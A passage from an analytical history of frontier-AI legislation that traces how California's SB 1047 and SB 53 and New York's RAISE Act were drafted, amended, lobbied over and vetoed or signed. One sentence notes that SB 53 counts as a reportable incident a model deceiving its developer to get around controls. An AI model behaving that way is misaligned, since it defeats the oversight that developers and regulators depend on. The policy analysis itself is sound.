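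The analysts also questioned the bill's threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Under the amended bill, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a new model under the law. OpenAI's guidance was that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, which the analysts put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or pieces of text. That is about one part in 65 million of the roughly 13 trillion tokens that leaked figures suggested OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The analysts doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

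The comparison is rough, because a change in behaviour is not a new dangerous ability and the analysts warned that the leak might be unreliable. But the analysts had found a real weakness, and their committee responded by letting the proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, reset the computing thresholds from 2027.

The staff who checked the bill also made mistakes. Their summary gives an advisory committee on open-source AI the power to levy fees and redefine covered models, but the bill's text gives both powers to the Division. The bill's text also omits a verb where it says that a new supervisory board "shall independent of the Department of Technology".

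### From the May letter to the August rewrite

Wiener had started negotiating in public before the Assembly hearing. On 20 May, after weeks of criticism on social media, he told developers in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that he was considering changes to the definitions of covered and derivative models. He said he had already rejected state licensing, automatic liability for damage and lawsuits by members of the public. He defended the perjury penalties by saying that nobody goes to prison for an honest mistake.

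By early June the bill covered only models that passed the computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Wiener's promise to startups was now in the text. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi expected the change to have little practical effect, because the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million.

Anthropic asked for much more. In a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, it offered to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes it requested (Anthropic, 2024). It objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It thought a state agency with no experience of building frontier models would do worse. It proposed that the law require companies to publish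 a safety plan and be honest about it, let them decide what the plan contained, and hold them liable if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

The bill came out of Appropriations in mid-August with most of its enforcement provisions rewritten. Calvin described the changes for one of the sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, often with a reason. The table lists them after the main June changes. Its last column matches each change to requests on the public record, which are weaker evidence than a drafting file would be.

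| Date | Old rule | New rule | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | 10^26 operations, or similar performance | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Startups and academics, by Wiener's account |
| 18 June | Shutdown reaches copies held by the developer or a cloud operator | Shutdown reaches only copies the developer controls | Open-source developers and the Chamber of Commerce |
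| 18 June | Optional accreditation of outside auditors | Compulsory outside audits from 2028 | Future of Life Institute, then committee staff |
| August | A new Frontier Model Division | No division; an existing agency takes its three main tasks and the board grows from five members to nine | Anthropic |
| August | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Statements to the Attorney General, with no new criminal liability | Anthropic and investors |
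| August | Civil penalties possible before any harm | Civil penalties only for harm or an imminent threat | Anthropic |
| August | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care", judged partly by the quality of the safety plan | Anthropic, for the link to the plan |
| August | Fine-tuning threshold set only in operations | A minimum of $10 million as well | Open-source developers; Anthropic proposed $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever was greater |
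| August | Uniform public prices for models and computing | No pricing rule | Anthropic; startups and larger companies, by Calvin's account |

Liability also became narrower in a way the table doesn't show. A developer would be liable only for harm that its model had caused or "materially enabled". If a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. Calvin presented this as a clarification of ordinary tort law. Wiener had argued in May that existing law already required developers to take reasonable care, and the August text brought the bill's central standard close to that. Beyond that, the bill mainly added the published plans, the audits and a list of factors for judging whether a company had been careful.

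Wiener confirmed part of this. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reports that he dropped the Division after asking AI companies for feedback, and made other changes for open-source developers. He told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he believed he had met the "core concerns" of Anthropic and many others. The amendments also removed the pricing rule, which one of his own sponsors, Economic Security California Action, had defended in the Senate analysis as a way to stop three large companies from favouring their partners.

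In a second letter, dated 21 August and addressed to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the new version of the bill halfway between its own proposal and the original. Anthropic did not get all the changes it wanted. The bill still required cloud companies to identify large customers and gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where Anthropic had wanted 15 days. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm occurred. Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but said it wasn't certain.

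More senators voted against the bill after the concessions, even though the August text was weaker than the one they had first approved. The Senate had passed the earlier version 32–1 in the spring. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the Assembly passed the rewritten version 49–15, and the final Senate vote was 29–9.

### Critics of the drafting

Some critics objected to California regulating these models at all. OpenAI (2024) thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, then argued that the subject should be left to the federal government, an objection that better wording could not have met. Other critics objected to particular clauses, and several of them relied on an outdated version of the bill or read it loosely.

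Lofgren (2024), a California representative and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote on 7 August that the bill made companies follow guidance that did not yet exist. Wiener (2024) replied four days later, pointing to a detailed NIST draft from July and to the companies' own pledges in Seoul. He added that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act. He could also have said that the June amendments only required developers to "consider" such guidance. Lofgren was right that a duty to test for catastrophic abilities is only as good as the available tests, and the NIST draft did not resolve that problem.

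She also warned that no entrepreneur would build on a model if its developer had a kill switch. Wiener answered that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. That was true of the June text, but the previous version also covered machines run by cloud companies. Its exception for openly licensed models was so hard to follow that the Chamber of Commerce quoted it as an example of bad drafting. Open-source developers had good reason to be confused, even if Wiener knew what he intended.

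The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the most detailed legal case against the bill, but parts of it were wrong. The firm claimed that the law would cover anyone who modified a covered model in any way. But the June text put the duties on developers, and defined a developer as someone who trained a model from scratch or fine-tuned one above the fine-tuning threshold. The firm also counted three existing models as above that threshold, but those models were trained from scratch, and the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered.

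The firm's point about perjury was stronger. Company officers would have had to swear to the "nature and magnitude" of harms a model might reasonably cause, which is a matter of judgement. The firm predicted that lawyers would tell startups to list every conceivable risk, making the certificates less informative. Wiener answered in May that perjury means lying on purpose, which didn't address that problem. He removed the penalty in August.

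The firm also complained that the bill did not tie its duties to California. Wiener told Lofgren that the duties applied to companies doing business in the state, but the June definitions of "developer" and "person" contain no such condition.

Open-source groups had a more fundamental concern about who should be responsible for a model after its release. Mozilla (2024) accepted that safety was a shared responsibility and asked for it to be divided proportionately. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, argued that companies have little or no control over a model once others have downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. The $10 million threshold and the "materially enabled" test reduced developers' exposure, but a developer that released a very capable model could still be liable if someone used it, or a lightly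 modified copy, to cause a catastrophe. Wiener wanted that result, so the disagreement was about policy and clearer drafting could not resolve it.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he described California as home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed that the state needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, but had two complaints about this bill.

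One of Newsom's objections was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In a passage quoted by The Hill, he wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

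The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had already raised the point about small models in April, when it told the Senate committee that the definition was both too broad and too narrow because it treated size as risk. Five months of amendments did not change that, since the bill had been based on a computing threshold from Wiener's first outline. The remark about basic functions is less convincing, because the safety duties concerned catastrophic harm and a developer did not take on new ones each time someone used its model to draft an email.

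Newsom's other complaint was that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science", as quoted in The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security*. He would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Lofgren had made much the same criticism in August. Staff had conceded part of it in June, when Sharp and Tosney wrote that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that one trained with a tenth as many might someday be dangerous. They had proposed letting a regulator adjust the threshold as evidence came in. Newsom wanted the evidence before regulating, and on the day of the veto he announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state work out its approach.

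## SB 53: an academic report turned into law

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three people to help California work out what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final report on 17 June 2025. Wiener's second frontier AI bill, SB 53, took much of its structure and several sentences from that report.

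### The working group

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors, all from Stanford, Berkeley or Carnegie and all working in a personal capacity. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of Carnegie. The three leads Newsom picked were not Wiener's allies. Wiener said in an episode of the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025) that two of them had opposed SB 1047 and the third was more sympathetic, but he didn't say which was which.

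The group sent a draft to 24 outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. It published the draft on 18 March 2025 and asked for comments through an online form with five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. It published the final version three months later, with a summary of the comments.

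The report gave the governor and other state officials eight principles and did not endorse any bill. Its authors summed up the principles as "trust but verify", meaning that the state should rely on what companies know about their own models, but make them publish more of it and give outsiders ways to check it.

Newsom had written that any AI law must rest on empirical evidence. Bommasani and colleagues started by widening what counts as evidence to include historical comparisons, modelling and simulation as well as harms that have already happened. They pointed out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They compared AI with tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies knew of dangers that the public didn't, and with seat belts and building codes, where rules had not held the industry back.

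"The California Report on Frontier AI Policy" also listed what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI thought its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Google had reported a similar early warning for cyberattacks. Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it couldn't rule out that they were needed.

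This only partly met the governor's request for a "trajectory analysis" of frontier models. The group made no forecast of its own, but repeated an international panel's finding that experts disagree about whether AI will improve slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. To address the missing evidence, it recommended laws that would produce more of it, such as compulsory disclosure and incident reporting. A legislator who wanted to act before the evidence was complete could now cite the governor's own advisers.

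### The narrow bill of early 2025

Wiener had started SB 53 in January 2025, before the group published anything. He told Frazier and colleagues that he took the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protection and the CalCompute public computing cluster, and said he would consider adding more once the report was out.

The 27 March version of SB 53 contained only the CalCompute and whistleblower provisions, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A consortium of 14 people would plan CalCompute, but only if the Legislature funded the work. The whistleblower rules would apply to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train a model. The analysis is signed with the initials CK, as is the committee's analysis of SB 1047.

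The bill had three outside sponsors:

- **Encode**, the youth organisation that had sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice.
- **Economic Security California Action**, another sponsor of SB 1047 and the main champion of CalCompute.
- **Secure AI Project**, a newcomer, whose co-founder Thomas Woodside spoke for it on the bill.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had drawn most of the criticism in 2024, was no longer a sponsor. But Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 there, was now Encode's general counsel, so some of the expertise behind the old bill carried over to the new one.

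The sponsors argued that whistleblower law had a gap. California protects employees who report violations of the law, but hardly any laws governed frontier models, so an engineer who reported a serious danger could have no protection. Many AI companies also used broad non-disclosure agreements. The Senate Judiciary Committee received no opposition to the bill, and the full Senate later passed it 37–0.

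That vote is weak evidence of support for the law that Newsom eventually signed. When the Senate's committees studied SB 53, it had no provisions on safety frameworks or incident reports. Only the Assembly's committees examined those provisions, and the Senate then had to accept or reject the Assembly's version.

### The July expansion

Wiener expanded the bill on 8 July, three weeks after the final report. The US Senate had just voted 99–1 against a ban on state AI laws, and Encode AI (2025) presented the amendments as California's chance to act. Its press release quoted Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, and described the new provisions as voluntary company commitments turned into law.

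The new text covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a safety framework, which the bill then called a safety and security protocol, and a transparency report for each new model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General within 15 days. The bill required them to explain truthfully what they did about catastrophic risks, but unlike SB 1047, it didn't set a standard for how safe a model had to be.

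The bill's drafters worked closely from the report. Six of the opening findings repeat its sentences with small changes, as the marked-up text shows in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Bommasani and colleagues had called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The bill makes an important change to that sentence by omitting third-party evaluations.

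The operative clauses also borrowed from the report. The Attorney General could redefine which developers the law covered. In doing so, the Attorney General had to consider how early a company could tell that it was covered and whether outsiders could verify this. Both tests come from the report's chapter on thresholds.

In a letter that the committee quoted at length, the sponsors, Secure AI Project and its allies, called the report "the foundation for SB 53" and matched its recommendations to the bill's provisions. They traced one numbered paragraph of the bill, on explaining the decision to release a risky model, to a single sentence in the report about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Tracing the text this closely suggests that they probably helped write the bill, though they don't say so in the letter. CalCompute came from SB 1047 instead, and does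 not appear in any of the report's eight principles.

The table compares the report's main recommendations with the bill as it stood on 5 September, after the later changes.

| The working group's advice | SB 53 in September 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish how they manage risks and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Large developers publish a safety framework and must comply with it | Adopted |
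| Companies publish the results of tests before release, and say how rigorous and independent any outside testing was | Large developers publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent of outsiders' involvement | Changed; the July text also required details of the testers' access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose |
| Whistleblower protection that may go beyond reports of lawbreaking | Protection for reports of serious danger, but only for employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Adopted for a small group |
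| Compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers must report, and members of the public may | Adopted, with a narrow definition of an incident |
| Thresholds that suit the law's purpose and can change | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the full duties; a state department recommends updates | Changed |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | No such protection | Left out |
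| More disclosure about training data and how people use the models | No such duty, though a 2024 California law covers training data | Left out |

The last row shows an important omission. Bommasani and colleagues relied on a Stanford index of developers' openness, in which the lowest average score, 15%, was for information about how models affect people after release. SB 53 will produce reports of rare and serious incidents, but almost no information about ordinary use.

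### The committee adds audits

The Assembly committee's July analysis ran to more than 50 pages, including the marked-up bill and long extracts from letters. It was broadly favourable, but its staff found that SB 53 left out one of the report's main themes, independent checking. Wiener agreed to a long list of committee amendments:

- Developers would hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks.
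- They would publish the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and say whether they could shut down a model they controlled.
- They would report an incident that posed an imminent danger to life within 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority.
- The bill would cover risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where the earlier text had said 100.
- Penalties would range from $10,000 for a minor, unknowing violation to $10 million for a repeated and knowing one that endangered life or risked catastrophe.

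Staff compared a developer without an auditor to a student grading their own exam, much as the Future of Life Institute had done the year before. They acknowledged that the working group had received comments that AI auditing was immature, and chose 2030 to give the market time to grow. The idea fitted the work of the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had two other bills on AI auditing under way that year.

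The report supports this amendment less than the committee's long quotations suggest. Bommasani and colleagues did praise third-party auditing when they drew lessons from other industries, but their specific proposals were about researchers who choose to test models and risk a ban under the companies' terms of service. They wanted a legal safe harbour for that work, and argued that thousands of outsiders would notice things a small team couldn't. The committee left out the safe harbour and added an auditor whom the developer selects and pays, which is closer to what Bommasani and colleagues called a second-party contractor.

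Staff also used the report selectively on company size. They quoted its view that computing power works best as an "initial filter", then added a second test of $100 million in annual revenue, citing a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. But the working group had warned against general tests based on a developer's size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. The group had also accepted that a revenue exemption might make sense if the aim was to shield startups, so the committee could have defended its choice. Instead, the committee didn't mention the warning, which the bill's opponents later quoted.

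### The September cuts

The next major version of the bill was printed on 5 September. John Bennett listed the changes in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which he wrote for a hearing six days later. He said the amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns" and that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

| | July, with the committee's amendments | September |
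|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published on the company's website | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
| Local rules on frontier models | No preemption | Preempted |
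| Incident reports | To the Attorney General | To the Office of Emergency Services |
| Updates to the definition of a covered developer | By the Attorney General, through regulation | By the Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The September text lowered the overall penalty cap but raised the maximum for minor violations. Under the July tiers, a company that unknowingly missed a publication deadline, without creating a serious danger, would have paid at most $10,000, and a first offender would have had 30 days to correct the violation. The September text replaced the tiers with a single ceiling of $1 million and required courts to set the amount according to the severity of the violation. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies then objected to a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

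The definition of a critical safety incident also narrowed. In July it covered any theft of a frontier model's weights, but by September it covered theft only if it led to death or bodily injury. If a foreign government stole a dangerous model, the developer would therefore have no duty under SB 53 to tell California until someone was hurt. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because criteria that are too loose overwhelm agencies with reports. But they had also praised reporting systems in other fields for catching near misses. The September definition still covers one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

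Contractors lost protection too. The working group had left open whether to cover them, saying that wider coverage would improve accountability but cost more to run. Bennett pointed out that the bill would therefore not protect outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model to find its weaknesses), who are often best placed to notice a problem.

A few provisions became stronger. Large developers now had to comply with their published frameworks as well as write and implement them. They had to review the frameworks every year and send the state a summary of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they chose and gave the state in writing. The July amendments would have exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue, but the bill now covered those that trained a frontier model. Their duties were light. They had to report incidents,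 respect whistleblower protections, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. In October, Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that these companies also had to disclose a summary of their safety policies. That requirement isn't on the committee's list, and his mistake suggests that the late changes were hard to track.

Many of the September changes match requests in the July letter from the Chamber's coalition. The coalition had objected to treating contractors as employees, to describing security measures in "specific detail", and to giving the Attorney General power over the law's scope. It had also asked for the bill to exclude publicly available information and harms to which a model made no material contribution, and the September text excluded both. But the coalition had argued from the start that the bill should target risky models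 whatever the size of the developer, and the September text moved further from this by raising the revenue test to $500 million. The letters that the committee quoted contain no explanation of where that figure came from.

Other opponents had less influence, perhaps because they had not kept up with changes to the bill. In July, Chamber of Progress attacked a threshold of $100 million in computing costs that had been in the March version but was no longer in the bill.

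### The governor's part in the text

Newsom had the most influence on SB 53 before its main provisions were written. He told legislators in his veto message what he would refuse, then chose the people who would propose an alternative. Wiener held back the most contested subjects until those people had published their report.

The September amendments also moved work into the governor's administration. Newsom runs the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology, whereas voters elect the Attorney General separately. This is what one would expect if the governor's staff had shaped the late text, but it doesn't prove that they asked for it. Other possible reasons are that the committee had questioned in July whether the Attorney General could respond quickly to an emergency, and that the Chamber's coalition had complained about letting officials without expertise make decisions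 about scope. Wiener described choosing an agency as one of the most annoying parts of legislating, because outside groups have favourites and the agencies often don't want the job.

The Attorney General kept the power to sue. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, so the law's scope can change only if the Legislature passes another bill and the governor signs it. This is slower than the process in the July text, and it fits poorly with the working group's advice that thresholds should be easy to update.

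After the bill passed, Senator Scott Wiener's supporters emphasized Governor Newsom's connection to it. Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued while Newsom was deciding whether to sign, said that SB 53 enacted the recommendations of Newsom's working group. It quoted Bruce Reed of the advocacy group Common Sense Media crediting both Wiener and "Governor Newsom's working group". It also acknowledged that the working group had not endorsed any bill. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September.

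### Anthropic's endorsement

Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of 56 supporters (Encode appears under three names). In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the company said it would have preferred a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, and thanked both Wiener and Newsom.

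Anthropic had good reason to be pleased with SB 53, which followed the approach in the company's 2024 letter on SB 1047, including the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident. The bill left out the liability for weak safety plans that Anthropic had offered to accept. Senator Scott Wiener's office says that SB 53 imposes no new liability for harm caused by AI.

Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalise what it and its main competitors already did. Its endorsement is therefore good evidence that companies can comply, but weaker evidence that compliance will make anyone safer. Anthropic argued that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might later cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and that a legal duty would stop any company from gaining an advantage that way. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the safety frameworks being demanding.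 Wiener conceded to Frazier and colleagues that a company without a safety policy could comply by saying so, though he expected public embarrassment to prevent this.

### What the academics added

The working group's authority was most useful as political cover. Wiener said that when he texted the outline of SB 1047 to investors and senior people in technology in 2023, "you could hear a pin drop". Companies and trade groups read and replied to the same kind of proposal when it came from a panel that the governor had appointed, with two of SB 1047's opponents among its leads. Basing SB 53 on the panel's work also made the bill harder to dismiss as one advocacy group's project, and a second veto would have meant that the governor was rejecting a bill built on his own advisers' work.

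It is hard to tell how much the academic report helped SB 53 pass. The bill was also far milder than SB 1047, with no shutdown duty, no new regulator and no ban on releasing dangerous models, so it might have passed without a report.

Bommasani and colleagues gathered what companies had disclosed about their models and explained why a legislature might act on it, but they did not test whether published frameworks or incident reports reduce risk. They admitted that the effects of transparency are often hard to measure. Some of the advice also came from a small group of people. According to a footnote, the chapter on incident reporting builds on an earlier recommendation to the federal government, which some of the same people had written.

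Both sides took their vocabulary from the report, which made the 2025 argument more precise than the one about SB 1047. The committee used the idea of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines, to defend the bill's definition of catastrophe. The Chamber's coalition used the same passage to argue that the definition was too broad. Both sides also stretched the report's meaning. In September, the coalition cited its caution about publishing specific security flaws as an argument against sending risk summaries to the state, although those summaries were confidential by then. New York later adopted much of SB 53's wording.

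The obvious democratic objection is that nobody elected the working group, and the governor appointed its leads just after vetoing a bill that both houses had passed. The group also chose its own scope. Newsom's request was about generative AI in general, but the group interpreted it as mainly concerning frontier models and left out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres.

The objection is stronger against the governor than against the academics. Their report had no legal force, they published their reasons, and anyone could comment on the draft, whereas the drafts of SB 1047 that circulated before February 2024 never became public. Legislators also departed from the report. They adopted a company-size test that it had warned against, left out the safe harbour for researchers, and added audits only to remove them two months later. Most of what survived was close to existing company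 practice, while the provisions that would have given outsiders more power to check a developer's claims mostly disappeared. If the academics had been setting the bill's limits, one would expect those provisions to have lasted. What industry would tolerate and what Newsom would sign better explain the limits, and Newsom could influence them both by commissioning the expert advice and by deciding whether to sign the bill.

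## The RAISE Act: a technically trained member and a governor's rewrite

New York Governor Kathy Hochul had more direct control over the text than Newsom, because she could rewrite a frontier AI bill after the Legislature passed it. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes got the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act through both houses in June 2025. Hochul signed it in December on the condition that the Legislature replace nearly all of its text with California's.

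Bores was unusually well prepared to write such a bill. He has a master's degree in computer science, specialising in machine learning, and spent nearly ten years in technology, about half of them at the data company Palantir. He also worked for a startup that used early transformers, the design behind today's language models. Its products "were not that great" and it went under, he said in Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*. He ran for office in 2022, promising to be the first Democrat in the state with a computer science degree. A common response was "So what?", he recalled in City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* (2025). His background makes the bill a strong test of whether a legislator's own knowledge can replace outside drafters.

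### What Bores took from California

Bores wrote his first draft in August 2024, before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In "The RAISE Act," a May 2025 episode of the *Cognitive Revolution* podcast, he said he started from the public debate over the California bill and accepted probably 95% of the published criticisms.

Some months later, MIT Technology Review saw an unpublished draft and described it in an article that appears in Government Technology as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. Bores had kept the California bill's safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protection, and the draft covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. He had dropped the regulatory board, the public computing cluster and the duty to be able to shut a model down, which had angered open-source developers.

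He also drew on the companies' promises. He told Andrews, in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, that the bill largely repeats what they pledged to the Biden administration and at the Seoul summit. SB 1047's sponsors had described their bill in much the same way.

The most original clause dealt with knowledge distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A distilled model could count as a frontier model even if its own training took far less than 10^26 operations. Bores told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that this was largely a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models had startled the industry. But the clause would not have covered the DeepSeek model that drew the most attention. By his account, that model was distilled from an OpenAI model that was itself below the threshold. A developer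 also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, and the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, recalled that DeepSeek had reported spending about $6 million on its model. The clause also would not have covered a model distilled from another distilled model, because the definition required a full-size frontier model as the starting point.

### Who saw the drafts

By his own account, Bores sent the August draft to five or six major AI developers and asked for marked-up changes. They sent more after he shared a new version in December and again after he published the bill in March. By May he estimated that he had accepted about 90% of their changes. He told City & State that he knew from his own career that some rules are impossible to comply with, and that he didn't want to write one.

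None of the companies' redlines is public, so the 90% is Bores's own estimate. It also counts edits and doesn't measure how much each one mattered. Jack Clark of Anthropic still complained that some key definitions were "overly broad/unclear", according to Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*.

There is much less information about advocates and academics. Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, backed the RAISE Act, and Bores cites support from prominent AI researchers, some venture capital firms and New York startups. In these interviews he doesn't say whether any of them read a draft before March or supplied wording. New York has no equivalent of California's outside sponsor, whose name goes into the official record, so an advocacy group could have helped write the bill without the record showing it. Bores does mention a group text among legislators from about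 six states who were working on frontier AI bills.

Aides barely appear in public accounts of the bill. The sponsors' announcement of the signing, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists Bores's chief of staff and Gounardes's communications director as press contacts. Neither the announcement nor Bores in his interviews credits an aide with any of the text. Someone had to reconcile several companies' red lines and turn them into instructions for the state's drafting commission. Bores may have done this himself, although he had more than 60 other bills.

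The only clue to how many drafts the commission wrote is the reference number at the foot of each bill's first page. The number is LBD00047-07-5 on the March text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and LBD00047-15-5 on the text that passed. If the middle figure counts versions, as it appears to, the state's lawyers had produced seven by introduction and fifteen by June, of which the Senate printed only three.

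### Three months in Albany

Bores introduced the Assembly bill on 5 March, according to AGORA's database entry *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and Gounardes followed in the Senate on 27 March. The Senate's actions, listed in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, came mostly in June, near the session's scheduled end on 17 June. The Senate printed amended versions on 3 and 9 June. On 12 June it moved the bill from the Internet and Technology Committee, which had held it since March without a recorded vote, to the Rules Committee and then passed it. The Assembly passed it the same day. The Assembly's own version had gone through the Science and Technology Committee to the Codes Committee, where the sponsors amended it again, according to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act*.

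A bill can move that quickly only if the leaders of both houses want it to. Their central staff, including the Speaker's Program and Counsel Staff in the Assembly, could therefore have asked for changes before letting it reach the floor. Whether they did is not public. California's committee staff published their objections to SB 1047 along with the amendments they wanted. No similar public document is known for RAISE, so its largest cuts before passage have no official explanation.

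In May, Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that outside audits were "really core to the bill" and whistleblower protections "extremely core". The text of 9 June has neither, so both were cut in the last few weeks. The penalties had probably changed before the interview, because he and Labenz discussed a maximum fine of $30 million, which isn't in the March text.

*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) suggests that the final law has no whistleblower section because existing New York law may already protect whistleblowers. That reasoning may have persuaded people in June, but a month earlier Bores had argued that existing law protected people who reported illegal conduct, and that his bill added protection for reporting a catastrophic risk that broke no law.

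The table compares the introduced and passed texts with the chapter amendment that replaced them.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | An outside auditor checks compliance every year; the developer publishes the report with redactions | None | None; large developers describe how they use third parties to assess risk |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not deploy them | Developer may not deploy them | No ban; large developers must follow their own published safety frameworks |
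| Maximum penalty | 5% of the developer's total computing cost for training frontier models; 15% for later violations | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, including over $5 million on one model | Developers that have spent over $100 million, counting only final training runs | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in annual revenue |

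The June change to fixed fines helped the biggest companies. Under the March text, a developer that had spent $2 billion on computing could have been fined up to $100 million for a first violation, ten times the June maximum. For developers that had spent less than $200 million, the June maximum was higher. Counting only final training runs also narrowed the bill's reach by excluding the cost of experiments and abandoned attempts.

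The release ban survived and was the most contested part of the June bill. It depended heavily on the developer's own judgement. Bores compared the ban to requiring a tobacco company to act once its own research linked cigarettes to cancer. Labenz pointed out that it would be hardest on companies such as Meta that let anyone download their models, because they can't stop others from removing the safeguards. Bores replied that the bill treated open and closed models alike, and that any board should be willing to say its products must not cause 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

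Critics asked how a developer could tell whether a risk was unreasonable. The AI Alliance told legislative leaders that developers can't foresee every harmful use and that the bill set no clear standard for a satisfactory safety plan. Bores answered that the law often relies on what a reasonable person would do, and that a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date. He also said that about as many people had asked for more detail as for less, which he took as a sign of balance. That is weak evidence, because a rule can draw complaints from both directions and still be unclear to the companies that must follow it.

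### Lobbying the governor

According to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), the Legislature didn't deliver the bill to Hochul until December. In May, Bores had described the chapter amendment as an advantage New York had over California. He said the sponsors could still add a better definition of a frontier model if researchers and companies settled on one by the end of the year.

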